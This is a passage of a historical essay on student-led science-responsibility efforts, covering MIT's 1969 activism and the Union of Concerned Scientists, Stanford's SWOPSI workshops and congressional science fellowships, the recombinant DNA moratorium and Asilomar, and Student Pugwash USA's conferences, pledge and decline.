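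The students had a more visible effect on the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems and did a great deal of military work. In 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory, by then renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a reprinted review of the reissued *March 4* book, warns against crediting the stoppage, since the administration began to consider the move seriously only after students tried to storm the building later in the spring of 1969.

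Separation was also not quite what SACC had requested. The group wanted MIT to keep its laboratories and refuse classified projects, and on 4 March Rubenzahl said explicitly that it was not asking MIT to get rid of the laboratories. Separation ended MIT's responsibility for the weapons work, but the work continued, and MIT's students and faculty lost what influence they had over it.

Chodos remembers SACC lasting a few more months and then dissipating as students graduated and moved away, but it was still active in November 1969. That month it sponsored a rally, after which nearly 300 of its members and their allies marched to MIT's administrative offices and sat in, as described in The Harvard Crimson's *200 NAC Protestors Stage Obstructive* (1969). Chodos missed this because he had gone back to Cornell by late spring. He had made almost no progress on his thesis during the year at MIT,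 and Feigenbaum told the audience on 4 March that he had not worked on his own for about four months.

### How the Union survived

Chodos had expected the Union to wither as professors returned to their laboratories, and it nearly did. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who later chaired it, described the decline in an interview with the historian Finn Aaserud, *Henry Kendall* (Aaserud, 1986). Many hundreds of people had nominally signed up in 1969, but by early 1972 only Kendall and Daniel Ford were keeping the organisation going. Kendall is not listed among the 48 original sponsors.

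Ford, a recent Harvard graduate working in economics, came across worrying information about nuclear reactor safety while studying the costs of pollution. In 1971 he asked the Union for technical help. He and Kendall became the main critics at long federal hearings on emergency core cooling, the systems meant to stop a reactor overheating if it loses its normal coolant. Kendall told Aaserud that in 1969 the Union had been repeating what many other groups were already saying. But on reactors it had technical information that no other critics had, and it soon became nationally known.

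At first the members paid for copying themselves. A donor in New York and several foundations then helped pay for the hearings, and in the second half of the 1970s the Union incorporated as a tax-exempt body and began asking the public for donations by mail. By 1986 it had 100,000 members and a budget of about $3.5 million. Most members were not scientists, and the board decided policy without a vote of the members. At its fortieth anniversary the Union had 80,000 members, a staff of 130 and a budget of almost $20 million, according to Physics Today's *In profile*.

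Kendall mentioned that a graduate student in nuclear engineering had helped with the reactor work but left after learning that a critic would have no future in the field. The student had the most relevant training but also risked the most by working on the problem, since Kendall was already an established physicist and Ford did not need a job in nuclear engineering.

The Union probably would not have been founded without the students of 1968. Eden traces the faculty statement directly to their draft, and he also describes something close to a comparison case. Early that autumn, some of MIT's liberal, antiwar faculty had proposed their own organisation, Group Delta, to anticipate political crises. It raised a substantial sum to defend a researcher who had refused conscription, met a few times and then lapsed because its members were busy with teaching and research. The students supplied a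 plan, a deadline and much of the labour. They deserve less credit for what the Union became, since Kendall and Ford rebuilt it around an issue that received little attention on 4 March.

### The Stanford workshops

In the autumn of 1969, Joel Primack and Robert Jaffe, graduate students in theoretical physics at Stanford, and Joyce Kobayashi, an undergraduate, launched the Stanford Workshops on Political and Social Issues (SWOPSI). Each workshop investigated a practical problem and usually wrote a report. Almost all carried full academic credit. The main account is *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974). Primack and von Hippel helped to lead one of the first ten workshops and had reason to present the programme favourably, but they also report its limits.

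A workshop on logging shows how the format could work. Allan Cox, a geophysicist who lived near the logging operations, and Dave Soper, a physics graduate student, led ten students through a three-month study. The students interviewed loggers and officials, and Cox sent them back if the first interview was poor. Their 100-page report reached county officials in early 1970. Most of the students left the effort once the report was finished, but Cox, Soper and local residents went on to lobby for a state law letting counties set stricter logging rules. The law passed that September, and San Mateo County adopted its own ordinance the next April.

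In one of the larger workshops, Edward Groth, a graduate student in biology, led more than 70 students in a year-long study of air pollution around San Francisco Bay, and the regional pollution agency appointed him to its technical panel. Primack and von Hippel count more than eighty workshops in the first three years, with about 1,700 undergraduate and 200 graduate enrolments. In their own judgment, more than half of the workshops had some effect outside the university.

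SWOPSI met serious opposition only when it studied Stanford itself. One group compared how professors and the Pentagon described the same Defense Department contracts. The Pentagon, for instance, described one professor's laser project as weapons research. Some of the engineering faculty pressed the university to rein in the programme. A Stanford representative went to the Pentagon to apologise for the report, but an official there replied that it was quite balanced and that his own daughter had helped write it. Stanford nevertheless refused to pay for SWOPSI's publications and barred it from seeking outside money for them. The number of new reports fell sharply.

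### From a workshop report to the congressional fellowships

The workshop that Primack, Jaffe and von Hippel helped lead studied how the federal government gets technical advice. The group concluded that Congress was too weak compared with the executive branch, and sent a questionnaire to every member of Congress. Eighty-two replied, about 15%, and most said that a lack of technical expertise put Congress at a serious disadvantage, though members who felt this way may have been more likely to reply. The group's short 1970 report, *Congress and Technology*, proposed fellowships that would bring scientists to work in Congress, and the group sent a copy to every member.

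Three years later the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose their first fellows. Primack and von Hippel write that several professional societies organised "such a program" in 1973, but they do not quite credit the workshop for it. *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows*, a 1977 paper by two officials (Scribner and Shoaf), credits many individuals, including members of Congress who urged the societies to act. According to the paper, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers already had a fellow working with Congress when the other two societies made their first selections. The Stanford group probably contributed, because it put the idea in print early and in front of every legislator, but some version of the fellowships might well have appeared without the group.

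The programme began with seven fellows, each spending a year in a congressional office. AAAS's *Program History* counts 4,645 alumni, but this includes fellows in federal agencies and the courts as well as Congress. The 2024–25 class had 281 members. The next had 148, of whom 38 were to serve in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025). Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that AAAS had added a group of congressional fellows specialising in AI for 2026–27.

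Of the 37 fellows who had finished by January 1977, 18 had gone into public policy or public service, 17 had returned to their previous positions and two had done something else. These figures come from Scribner and Shoaf, who helped to run the programme and had no comparison group. The physical society also selected applicants for a strong interest in applying science to social problems, so some of the 18 might have reached policy work anyway. The fellowship clearly changed the careers of a few fellows. Benjamin Cooper, one of the first, gave up a physics post at Iowa State University that was about to become permanent to stay on a Senate committee's staff.

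Later evidence is thinner. AAAS's *About Alumni* reports that 76% of alumni continued to advocate for specific policies and 88% gained lasting professional connections. These figures are self-reported and include no comparison with similar scientists who didn't have a fellowship. Memories can also exaggerate the effect. Jessica Tuchman Mathews, another of the first fellows, said in The Scientist's *Science Fellows Lend Expertise While Learning Politics* (1989) that the seven of them more than doubled the number of PhDs working in Congress. Scribner and Shoaf's rough estimate implies that about 20 professional staff already had a doctorate or a medical degree, in which case seven more would have been an increase of about a third.

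### Why the student committee ended and the others lasted

Turnover is the simplest explanation for SACC's end, since two of its three founders were at MIT for a single year and it had no arrangement for replacing them. But the faculty Union also shrank, to two active people within three years, even though it had permanent professors and distinguished sponsors. The sponsors lent their names in 1969 and then went back to their usual work. Frickel and Gross's theory, which stresses high-status support, would not by itself have predicted such a steep decline.

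The Union recovered once it had a problem it understood better than its opponents did, two people willing to spend years on it, and eventually a steady income. SACC had none of these. Its members were trying to end a war, reform MIT and change national spending priorities all at once, mostly during time meant for their theses. Radical politics alone probably did not cause SACC's end, since Science for the People, a radical scientists' group also formed in 1969, lasted for two decades.

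The fellowships depended much less on devotion. Professional societies paid for them and ran the selection, congressional offices wanted the help, and a new class started each year, so nobody had to stay for the programme to continue. The fellowships also required little of the institutions involved. A society could sponsor a fellow without taking a position on any weapon, and a university lost nothing when one of its physicists spent a year in Washington. SACC, by contrast, wanted MIT to turn down military contracts, which would have cost it money and divided its faculty.

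## Recombinant DNA: a graduate student's experiment, the moratorium and Science for the People

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described her planned research to a summer class, and the instructor was so alarmed that he called her supervisor. Five years later NIH issued its safety guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, which senior biologists had written with little public involvement. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, thought the public should decide, and in 1976 some of its members argued this before the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

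### The experiment Mertz gave up

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from two sources with enzymes and join the pieces. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Biologists clone a gene by putting the joined molecule into a bacterium. The bacterium and its descendants copy the foreign DNA along with their own, and within a day there can be billions of identical copies.

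Mertz joined the laboratory of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, in December 1970. Berg wanted to join a plasmid to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters. According to Mertz's notes to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Laboratory Notebooks, 1970-1975*, once David Jackson, a postdoc, had made the joined molecule, she would put it into the bacterium *E. coli* and find out whether the virus's DNA replicated there and whether any of its genes worked. If the DNA replicated, she could use bacteria to grow defective forms of the virus that could not reproduce on their own.

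Mertz had little experience with animal cells, so she took a three-week course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, the young virologist who taught it, led a discussion of safety, and Mertz told the class about her planned experiment. Pollack objected at once, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), which draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. He called Berg, who was 14 years older and far better known. Berg recalled in *Discover* that he was annoyed and told Pollack to go to hell.

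Berg then asked friends and colleagues what they thought. In an old recording played in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), from the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, he explains that he would have accepted the risk if he alone had faced it, but doubted he could accept it for the people around him. He halted the experiment before the end of 1971.

### Who decided to stop

Mertz has given different accounts of her own part in this. In the 1977 interview, she said she had told Berg that she would not pursue the project. As an undergraduate at MIT, she had taken a class in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed how genetic manipulation could be misused. She told the interviewer that she had largely shared the radical view that scientists should not develop genetic engineering.

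In her later accounts, she describes a smaller role for herself. She writes in the notes to her laboratory notebooks that Berg's laboratory agreed to "a self-imposed moratorium" until the wider scientific community could settle the safety questions. She told Distillations that it was distressing to have a good project halted, but that the decision was not a graduate student's to make. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's archive biography states that Berg imposed the moratorium.

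The interview is closer to the events, but Mertz gave it at the height of a public controversy over genetic engineering. A November 1973 letter that Yi quotes fits the later version better. In it, Mertz told a colleague that a fellow student had helped to clone frog DNA in bacteria, and added, "Think of the possibilities." She may well have been both excited and uneasy. Either way, only Berg could stop the work for the whole laboratory.

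The halt covered only the step of putting the joined DNA into living cells. Jackson still made the molecule that October, using six enzymes. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a junior professor, found a much easier way. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that short single strands stick out at the ends. Any two pieces that EcoRI has cut will therefore stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join. Mertz told Distillations that a bright high school student could now make recombinant DNA.

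She used the method to join SV40 to the plasmid in June 1972, but sterilised the product and did not clone it. She thinks she could probably have cloned it six months before the scientists who first succeeded began their experiments. Restrictions on growing such DNA in bacteria lasted until 1978, by which time she had finished her doctorate using other methods. She gave up a famous result, but one laboratory's caution no longer offered much protection, because her own discovery had made the risky experiments far easier for everybody else.

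### The Singer-Söll letter and the moratorium

*An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that Berg and Pollack organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973. Nearly 100 scientists discussed dangerous habits such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit of controlling cancer. Berg compared carrying on without safeguards to playing Russian roulette with other people's welfare. When he tested his own staff, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none reported illness.

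Two months later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), joined plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and cloned the result. Boyer announced this in June at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting. Some of the younger scientists there, many in their late twenties, told Maxine Singer, a co-chair of the conference, that they were worried. Singer arranged a short debate, and a majority of those attending voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which the journal Science published, Singer and her co-chair Dieter Söll warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for an expert committee.

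Young researchers also pushed the work forward. John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, cloned frog DNA with Cohen and Boyer in 1973 and did not tell Berg until it was done. Morrow had watched Mertz abandon her experiment and chose a frog gene that he thought would raise fewer safety concerns. But his work showed that bacteria could copy animal genes, which made the technique much more attractive. Other scientists soon asked Berg and Cohen for materials. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

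The Academy turned to Berg for advice. In April 1974 he met a small group at MIT that included the biologists David Baltimore and James Watson, and in July they published a letter with 11 signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
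- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The letter's signers asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. The letter had no legal force, but scientists largely complied. The zoologist Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, told Distillations that the signers could make such a request because the field was small and they knew basically everybody in it.

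### Asilomar

The signers had promised a conference on how to resume the work safely. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, dates it to 24–27 February 1975. It took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where Berg had also held the 1973 meeting. Berg and Baltimore organised it with Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. Berg and Baltimore were professors, and Singer led a research section at NIH.

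Baltimore counted 86 American scientists, 53 scientists from abroad and 16 journalists. A few lawyers also attended. Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting for Rolling Stone, remembers few people under about 35. The organisers briefly considered inviting Signer, but when one of them asked him about biological risks, he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him.

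Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. For two days the scientists mostly described their experiments. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled them queuing at the only payphone to tell colleagues about work they wanted to start. Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed any rules because nobody could measure the risks.

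On the last evening, Capron, a lawyer, told the scientists that the group was not competent to weigh risks against benefits because that was a decision for society. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, explained that an injured person could sue the scientists and their universities, and that a jury would decide the case. The organisers worked late into the night on rules that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with stricter containment than the one below. They also recommended developing a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The next morning the participants approved the statement, with only a handful voting against.

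### How the rules became binding and then loosened

The vote was not binding. The rules became enforceable because NIH paid for much of the research. Its advisory committee adopted interim rules immediately after the conference, and in June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Private companies could ignore the guidelines. More than a dozen bills in Congress would have imposed wider controls, but biologists, including several who had organised the moratorium, lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

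The guidelines changed what researchers did. They required anyone cloning the natural human insulin gene to use a laboratory at the highest containment level. Boyer, who had just co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, wanted to avoid this requirement, so he had chemists build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

By early 1978 Berg could count more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and no sign of harm. Researchers had also tried some of the feared experiments in a top-security laboratory, with reassuring results, and biologists had bred the weakened *E. coli*. NIH loosened its rules at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without the guidelines, so the safety record did not prove them useless. But Cohen later complained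 that the signers had based their recommendations on notions that came "out of thin air", and Watson called the moratorium an emotional response.

### Science for the People and the 1969 warning

The radicals had raised a different worry earlier. In November 1969 Jon Beckwith, a 33-year-old biologist at Harvard Medical School, his postdoc James Shapiro and a medical student, Larry Eron, were among a group that isolated a gene from a bacterium. They used the result to warn that such work could lead to the genetic manipulation of people. At a press conference Beckwith and Shapiro said that "the bad far outweighs the good" in their own research. Shapiro announced he was leaving science.

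Many colleagues were hostile or amused, and The New York Times compared the pair to the first people to make fire, who must also have seen the danger. The research went on, but the warning reached some younger biologists. It had helped interest Signer in the subject, and Mertz said in a 1977 interview that she had been thinking of the Beckwith and Shapiro controversy when Pollack objected to her plan.

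In Science for the People, students influenced professors as well as the reverse. Beckwith, who became a leading member, recalls getting heavily involved after discovering that two students in his laboratory belonged to the group. He opposed recombinant DNA for reasons well beyond safety. Beckwith (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*, explained that his laboratory had decided not to use the technique even for experiments that posed no health hazard. He feared that governments and employers would blame poverty, unrest or industrial disease on people's genes and offer a "genetic fix". He noted that most scientists in 1969 had said purifying human genes was decades away, but it had taken four years.

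Before Asilomar, members of the group, including Ausubel, Beckwith and the MIT biologist Jonathan King, wrote to the participants in *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. According to Distillations, they likened the conference to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. Pollack had given up his own place at the conference and suggested Beckwith for it, but Beckwith declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether.

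The group set out its case at greater length in Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976). It argued that research directors had a stake in their own experiments and had acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury". The NIH committee that drafted the guidelines consisted of 15 such directors. Nobody had consulted public health specialists or the technicians who would handle the bacteria and face the greatest exposure. The group wanted technicians, cleaners and clerical staff on every local safety committee. It also claimed that criticism from it and others had forced the NIH committee to revise its first draft.

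### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory at the second-highest containment level and needed the city's permission. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a Cambridge councillor heard about the plan at a university meeting, the day after watching a film about a deadly microbe from space. She told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with Harvard. The council called public hearings, and Science for the People handed out flyers that helped fill the room.

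The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and Singer brought a copy with her. King, then in his early thirties, testified against the laboratory. He told the council that people in MIT's laboratories did get sick, and that the decision whether to go ahead was a matter of social policy for the taxpayers who bore the risk. Students and community activists also spoke, and the critics included two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. Councillor Saundra Graham wondered why scientists had left the council to deal with the matter at all.

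Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. The council settled for three months and appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They met twice a week for more than four months, visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and Wald, and spent over 100 hours on testimony and deliberation.

In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Laboratories would have to monitor their workers' health and check whether the altered organisms survived or escaped. The council turned these recommendations into the first city law on recombinant DNA. Unlike the federal guidelines, it covered privately funded research.

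The law helped the industry that its supporters distrusted. King thinks companies came to Cambridge partly because they knew what the rules were, and Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* also credits the city's policies with helping to make it a centre of biotechnology. By the time Harvard's new laboratory for recombinant DNA was ready, NIH had relaxed the guidelines so much that the university no longer needed the space, which became offices.

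### A model of responsibility or a closed meeting

Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder* that scientists have often held up Asilomar as proof that they can regulate themselves, and that its safety protocols remain in force in the United States. Asilomar's defenders have a good case on the narrow question of laboratory safety. The people who wanted to do the experiments stopped some of them before anyone was harmed, agreed on rules within days and accepted limits that delayed their own work. If self-interest had governed the whole process, the first rules would probably have been much weaker.

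The exclusion of wider questions is harder to defend. Berg later said it was deliberate, because time was short and the applications were too speculative to discuss. But in November 1974, three months before the conference, Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's cloning technique. Commercial use was therefore close enough that a university was already preparing for it. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the conference, but most participants did not know about it. Cobb told Distillations that the conference would have collapsed if a journalist had found out.

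Asilomar and Cambridge were less opposed than historians now often suggest when they contrast a secretive meeting of experts with an open, democratic one. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how an oral-history collection on the controversy helped turn Cambridge into a myth of its own. Cambridge's residents decided who had to follow the rules and added some checks, but they took the technical core of the rules from the scientists. Their decision also left out human genetic engineering, which had troubled Beckwith from the start.

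### Junior warnings and senior authority

Younger people raised the alarm at several points, but none of them had the power to make rules. A graduate student's plan and a young instructor's objection led to a halt in one laboratory because Berg, who ran it, had the authority to stop the work. The worried scientists at the Gordon Conference reached the Academy through Singer, the conference's co-chair and a friend of Berg's. After that, established scientists wrote the letter, chose whom to invite and drafted the rules, and a government agency enforced them. This fits Frickel and Gross's prediction that junior people need senior allies.

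Mertz and Pollack probably made only a modest difference, mostly to when the debate began. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a second origin for the debate, a summer school in Erice, Sicily, where Berg lectured on his SV40 work in July or August 1971 and about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Pollack had already objected by then, so Berg may have arrived with the problem on his mind, but the length of the discussion suggests that others would soon have raised it. Cohen and Boyer's result would have caused concern in 1973 anyway. But without Pollack's call, Berg's laboratory might have put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria before anyone had discussed how to do it safely.

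How people framed their worries seems to have mattered at least as much as their rank. Pollack and the Gordon Conference scientists warned of infections, a risk biologists could reduce with better equipment and weaker bacteria. Beckwith, a professor, asked colleagues to consider giving up a powerful technique because of what society might do with it, but hardly any did. Wald admitted at a public forum in 1977 that people turned to safety with relief because it was a smaller and more manageable subject.

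The guidelines and the Cambridge law clearly lasted as policy. There is much less evidence that researchers kept working on safety or that scientific culture changed. In early 1977 a postdoc at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That is one person's impression of one very competitive laboratory, but it dates from only about two years after Asilomar.

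Speaking up could also strain relationships with colleagues. King told Distillations that for some years after he testified in Cambridge, colleagues he knew well walked past him without saying hello. He kept his post at MIT and campaigned on biological hazards for decades, helping other cities write their own rules.

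## Student Pugwash: campus chapters and an ethics pledge since 1979

Student Pugwash USA brings students together to discuss the ethics of science and technology. Since 1979 it has run conferences and campus chapters and promoted a pledge to consider the consequences of one's work. Unlike the student committee at MIT, it takes no side on policy. In 1994 it reported being on more than 200 campuses, but it is now a much smaller membership organisation.

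### From the Pugwash Conferences to a student group

The name comes from the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss arms control and other dangers. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed just before his death. It called on scientists to meet and discuss the threat of thermonuclear war. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, did so in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, drew up the agenda with Eugene Rabinowitch of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. As Rotblat explains in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), participants represented only themselves and journalists usually stayed out, so people could speak freely. The conferences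 and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Members' children often came to the conferences, and some wanted to introduce other young people to the discussions. The organisers formally invited a few students in 1970. Separate student groups were harder to accept, according to a history by International Student/Young Pugwash (ISYP), the network that now links them. Senior members doubted that such groups were desirable or feasible, and were unsure how they should relate to Pugwash itself. Since the conferences depended on eminent people talking in private, some members may have worried about students using the Pugwash name in public. Martin Kaplan, then secretary-general, did much to win approval for the groups.

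Keeping Pugwash exclusive also had a drawback. In 1987 Frank Barnaby warned that the group's failure to attract young scientists would prove fatal, and he partly blamed its elitism. He wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that only about 1,000 of the world's 2.5 million research scientists had ever attended.

Jeffrey Leifer and fellow students at the University of California, San Diego, founded the American group in 1979 and held its first conference that June. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Endowment for the Humanities funded it with a $90,000 grant, according to UC San Diego's *Applicants being sought for Pugwash conference* (1979). Leifer had recently graduated, and Sanford Lakoff, who chaired the political science department, was faculty coordinator. They planned for 75 students, chosen from several hundred applicants. The speakers listed in UC San Diego's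 *Invitation to attend U.S. Student Pugwash Conference* (1979) included Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The group therefore began with the senior allies and outside money that a movement needs, according to Frickel and Gross.

### Conferences, chapters and a rule against taking sides

Student Pugwash USA held an international conference roughly every two years during the 1980s and 1990s. Its *Science and Technology for the 21st Century* describes the eighth, held over a week at Johns Hopkins University in June 1994. The organisers sent more than 14,300 posters and application packs and received 171 full applications. Each applicant wrote a paper on one of six themes, which ranged from human genetics to preventing wars. Applicants in the United States could work with a mentor.

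Ninety-one students from 25 countries attended, along with about 65 experts. Every morning, groups of about 15 students spent three hours with several experts and a trained facilitator. The experts ate and slept in the same buildings as the students, which gave both groups plenty of time to talk informally. Each student wrote a plan for what to do at home, such as starting a chapter or giving talks.

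Only 28% of the students came from the sciences, while 41% came from the social sciences. That mix suited a broad discussion and may have helped people heading for policy jobs. But it meant most participants were unlikely to work in the laboratories whose practices a safety-minded field would need to change.

Students at a 1983 conference started the chapter network. By 1994, according to the same conference report, it covered more than 200 university, college and high school campuses and had grown by 300% in three years. This implies about 50 campuses in 1991, so most chapters must have been new. The report doesn't give the number of members or how often the chapters met.

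Chapters could debate almost any ethical question in science, but the organisation did not prescribe answers. Student Pugwash USA still welcomes any opinion backed by evidence. Members may conclude that one energy policy is best, for example, but a chapter may not tell them to vote for a politician who supports it. The organisation can put members who want to campaign in touch with allied groups. It does treat some factual questions as settled. In the 1980s it held debates on whether people were causing climate change, but now it debates only what to do about it.

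Some students came because of this openness. *GW students discuss science and technology at Pugwash conference* (The GW Hatchet, 1999) quotes Julie Desai, a graduate student in public health, praising the organisation for not promoting "a certain message or way of thinking". Speakers sometimes took this openness further than the audience wanted. At the same conference, someone asked a National Security Council official and a newspaper reporter to debate their opposing views on terrorism, but the reporter refused, saying that this was not "Crossfire", a combative television programme.

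### The pledge and its signers

People who sign the pledge promise to work for a world that uses science and technology responsibly, and not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. They also promise to "consider the ethical implications of my work before I take action" throughout their careers. British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* credits the founders of Student/Young Pugwash with the wording, while University of Michigan Student Pugwash's *The Student Pugwash Pledge* traces the idea to Rotblat's writings.

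The students seem to have influenced Rotblat in turn. When he called at a meeting for scientists to have an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, a cancer researcher in the audience pointed out that Student Pugwash USA already promoted one, according to Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath*. In 1999 Rotblat recommended the students' pledge in *Science*.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert replied that nobody can predict where basic research will lead. Biologists who transferred nuclei between frog cells in the 1960s wanted to know how embryos develop, and cloning was incidental. Wolpert also thought the pledge would prevent scientists from working for the army or the defence industry, and he wanted elected representatives to decide how society uses knowledge.

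His first objection doesn't quite fit the pledge's wording, since a person can consider the likely consequences of a project without being able to foresee all of them. The second assumes that the pledge bans weapons work, but the text leaves that open. A signer could argue that a weapon meant to deter attack is not intended to harm anyone. This flexibility is also a weakness, because two signers could make opposite decisions about the same weapons job and both believe they had kept their promise. A pledge to refuse money from a named programme, like the one physicists organised against missile defence in 1985–86, is much easier to check.

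Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* reports that thousands of students signed the original pledge in the 1990s and 2000s but gives no exact count. British Pugwash's online form lists 53 people. By 2000 the American office had a pledge coordinator, according to *Chicago conference of Student Pugwash USA* (Moden, 2000). Nobody appears to have published a study of whether signers later refused a job, changed a project or raised a concern because of the pledge.

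Student Pugwash USA relaunched the pledge in 2021 and made it much more demanding. Participants now spend eight to ten hours studying ethics, write an essay or do a similar project, and may adapt the pledge's wording to their own field. Reviewers can return work that shows too little commitment. The organisation may contact participants a year later to ask whether the pledge affected their actions, but it does not appear to have published any replies. The extra work probably makes a signature mean more, but it also worsens selection bias, since people willing to write an essay about research ethics are likely to care about the subject already.

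### An evaluation without published results

At the end of the 1994 conference, 73% of the students completed a survey. Of those who responded, 61% rated the week "excellent" and 82% said it had helped them make decisions about their studies or careers. These answers are encouraging, but students gave them at the end of an intense week, before acting on any decision. Several students did later arrange internships at the experts' organisations.

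The organisation planned a better test at its twentieth-anniversary conference, which brought 202 participants from 31 countries to San Diego in 1999. This was the first international conference to which it had invited alumni. *Student Pugwash USA 20th Anniversary Conference* (Moden, 1999) announced an in-depth evaluation of two decades of work, with assessments before and after the meeting and a follow-up one year later.

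Student Pugwash USA does not appear to have published the results. They may be in its archives, which it is digitising. Even complete results would need careful reading, because alumni who travel to a reunion are more likely than others to think the organisation changed their lives.

The few careers that are easy to trace went in quite different directions:

- Hal Harvey, an alumnus, was running the Energy Foundation by 1999.
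- Michael Berger attended the first conference, coordinated the 1983 one and by 1994 was an analyst at the Defense Department.
- Chuck Chung, once the elected co-chair of the student network, became an engineer who works on sensors and other tiny devices, according to Student Pugwash USA's *SPUSA Board*.
- Jeff Porten, another former student co-chair, became an independent computing consultant and now chairs the board.

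Sandra Ionno Butcher, who directed Student Pugwash USA in 1999, later became executive director of the international Pugwash Conferences and then ran a British health charity, according to FCNL's *International Student/Young Pugwash and Student Young Pugwash-UK*. All five worked for the organisation, joined its board or spoke at its reunion, so they are probably more committed than the average member. Even so, only some made a career of reducing the dangers of technology.

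### Grants and the decline of the chapters

In 1994 Student Pugwash USA listed eight staff in Washington, including a full-time chapter coordinator. Grants paid for much of this. In 1990 the National Science Foundation paid about 15% of the cost of the conference and chapter programmes, and noted that the organisation was still working out how to become financially stable in the long term.

Its largest known supporter was the MacArthur Foundation, a private grant-maker in Chicago. The foundation gave $25,000 for the national office in 1985, according to MacArthur Foundation's *International Student Pugwash*. MacArthur Foundation's *Student Pugwash* lists seven more grants between 1986 and 2004, totalling $2.09 million, and none since. Student Pugwash's revenue had fallen to $345 by its 2017 tax return, according to Holdings' *Student Pugwash USA*, a listing of charity data.

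| Year | Attendance and chapters | Known income |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | About 75 student places at the first conference | $90,000 from two federal agencies |
| 1985–86 | No figure | $325,000 from MacArthur, $82,500 from the National Science Foundation |
| 1990 | No figure | $300,000 from MacArthur |
| 1993–94 | 91 students at the conference, more than 200 campuses | $325,000 from MacArthur, $103,900 from the National Science Foundation |
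| 1996 | No figure | $220,000 from MacArthur |
| 1998–2000 | 202 people in San Diego, about 75 at a one-day event in Chicago | $345,000 from MacArthur and an NIH conference award of unstated size |
| 2001–04 | No figure | $600,000 from MacArthur in two grants |
| 2017 | No figure | Total revenue of $345 |

Without yearly counts of chapters, we cannot tell whether they closed before or after the money ran out. Losing the grants probably hurt them badly, though, because student leaders graduate every few years and a national office can help find and train their successors.

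Pugwash still attracted some foundation money. Carnegie Corporation's *US Pugwash* lists six grants to the senior American group between 2007 and 2017, worth about $3.4 million. One, for $771,000, came in the same year the student organisation had $345 in revenue. Carnegie made these grants under its peace and security programme, so students might not have been able to win them.

In 2020 Student Pugwash USA opened membership to individuals, who no longer need a chapter to take part. Students pay $12 a year and most other people pay $60. Non-students join a new branch, the Rotblat Society, which is also meant to give graduates a way to stay involved. To reach more campuses, the organisation co-sponsors events with other student groups, which it calls "virtual chapters". The organisation publishes no current number of members or chapters, and the latest news item on its website dates from February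 2022.

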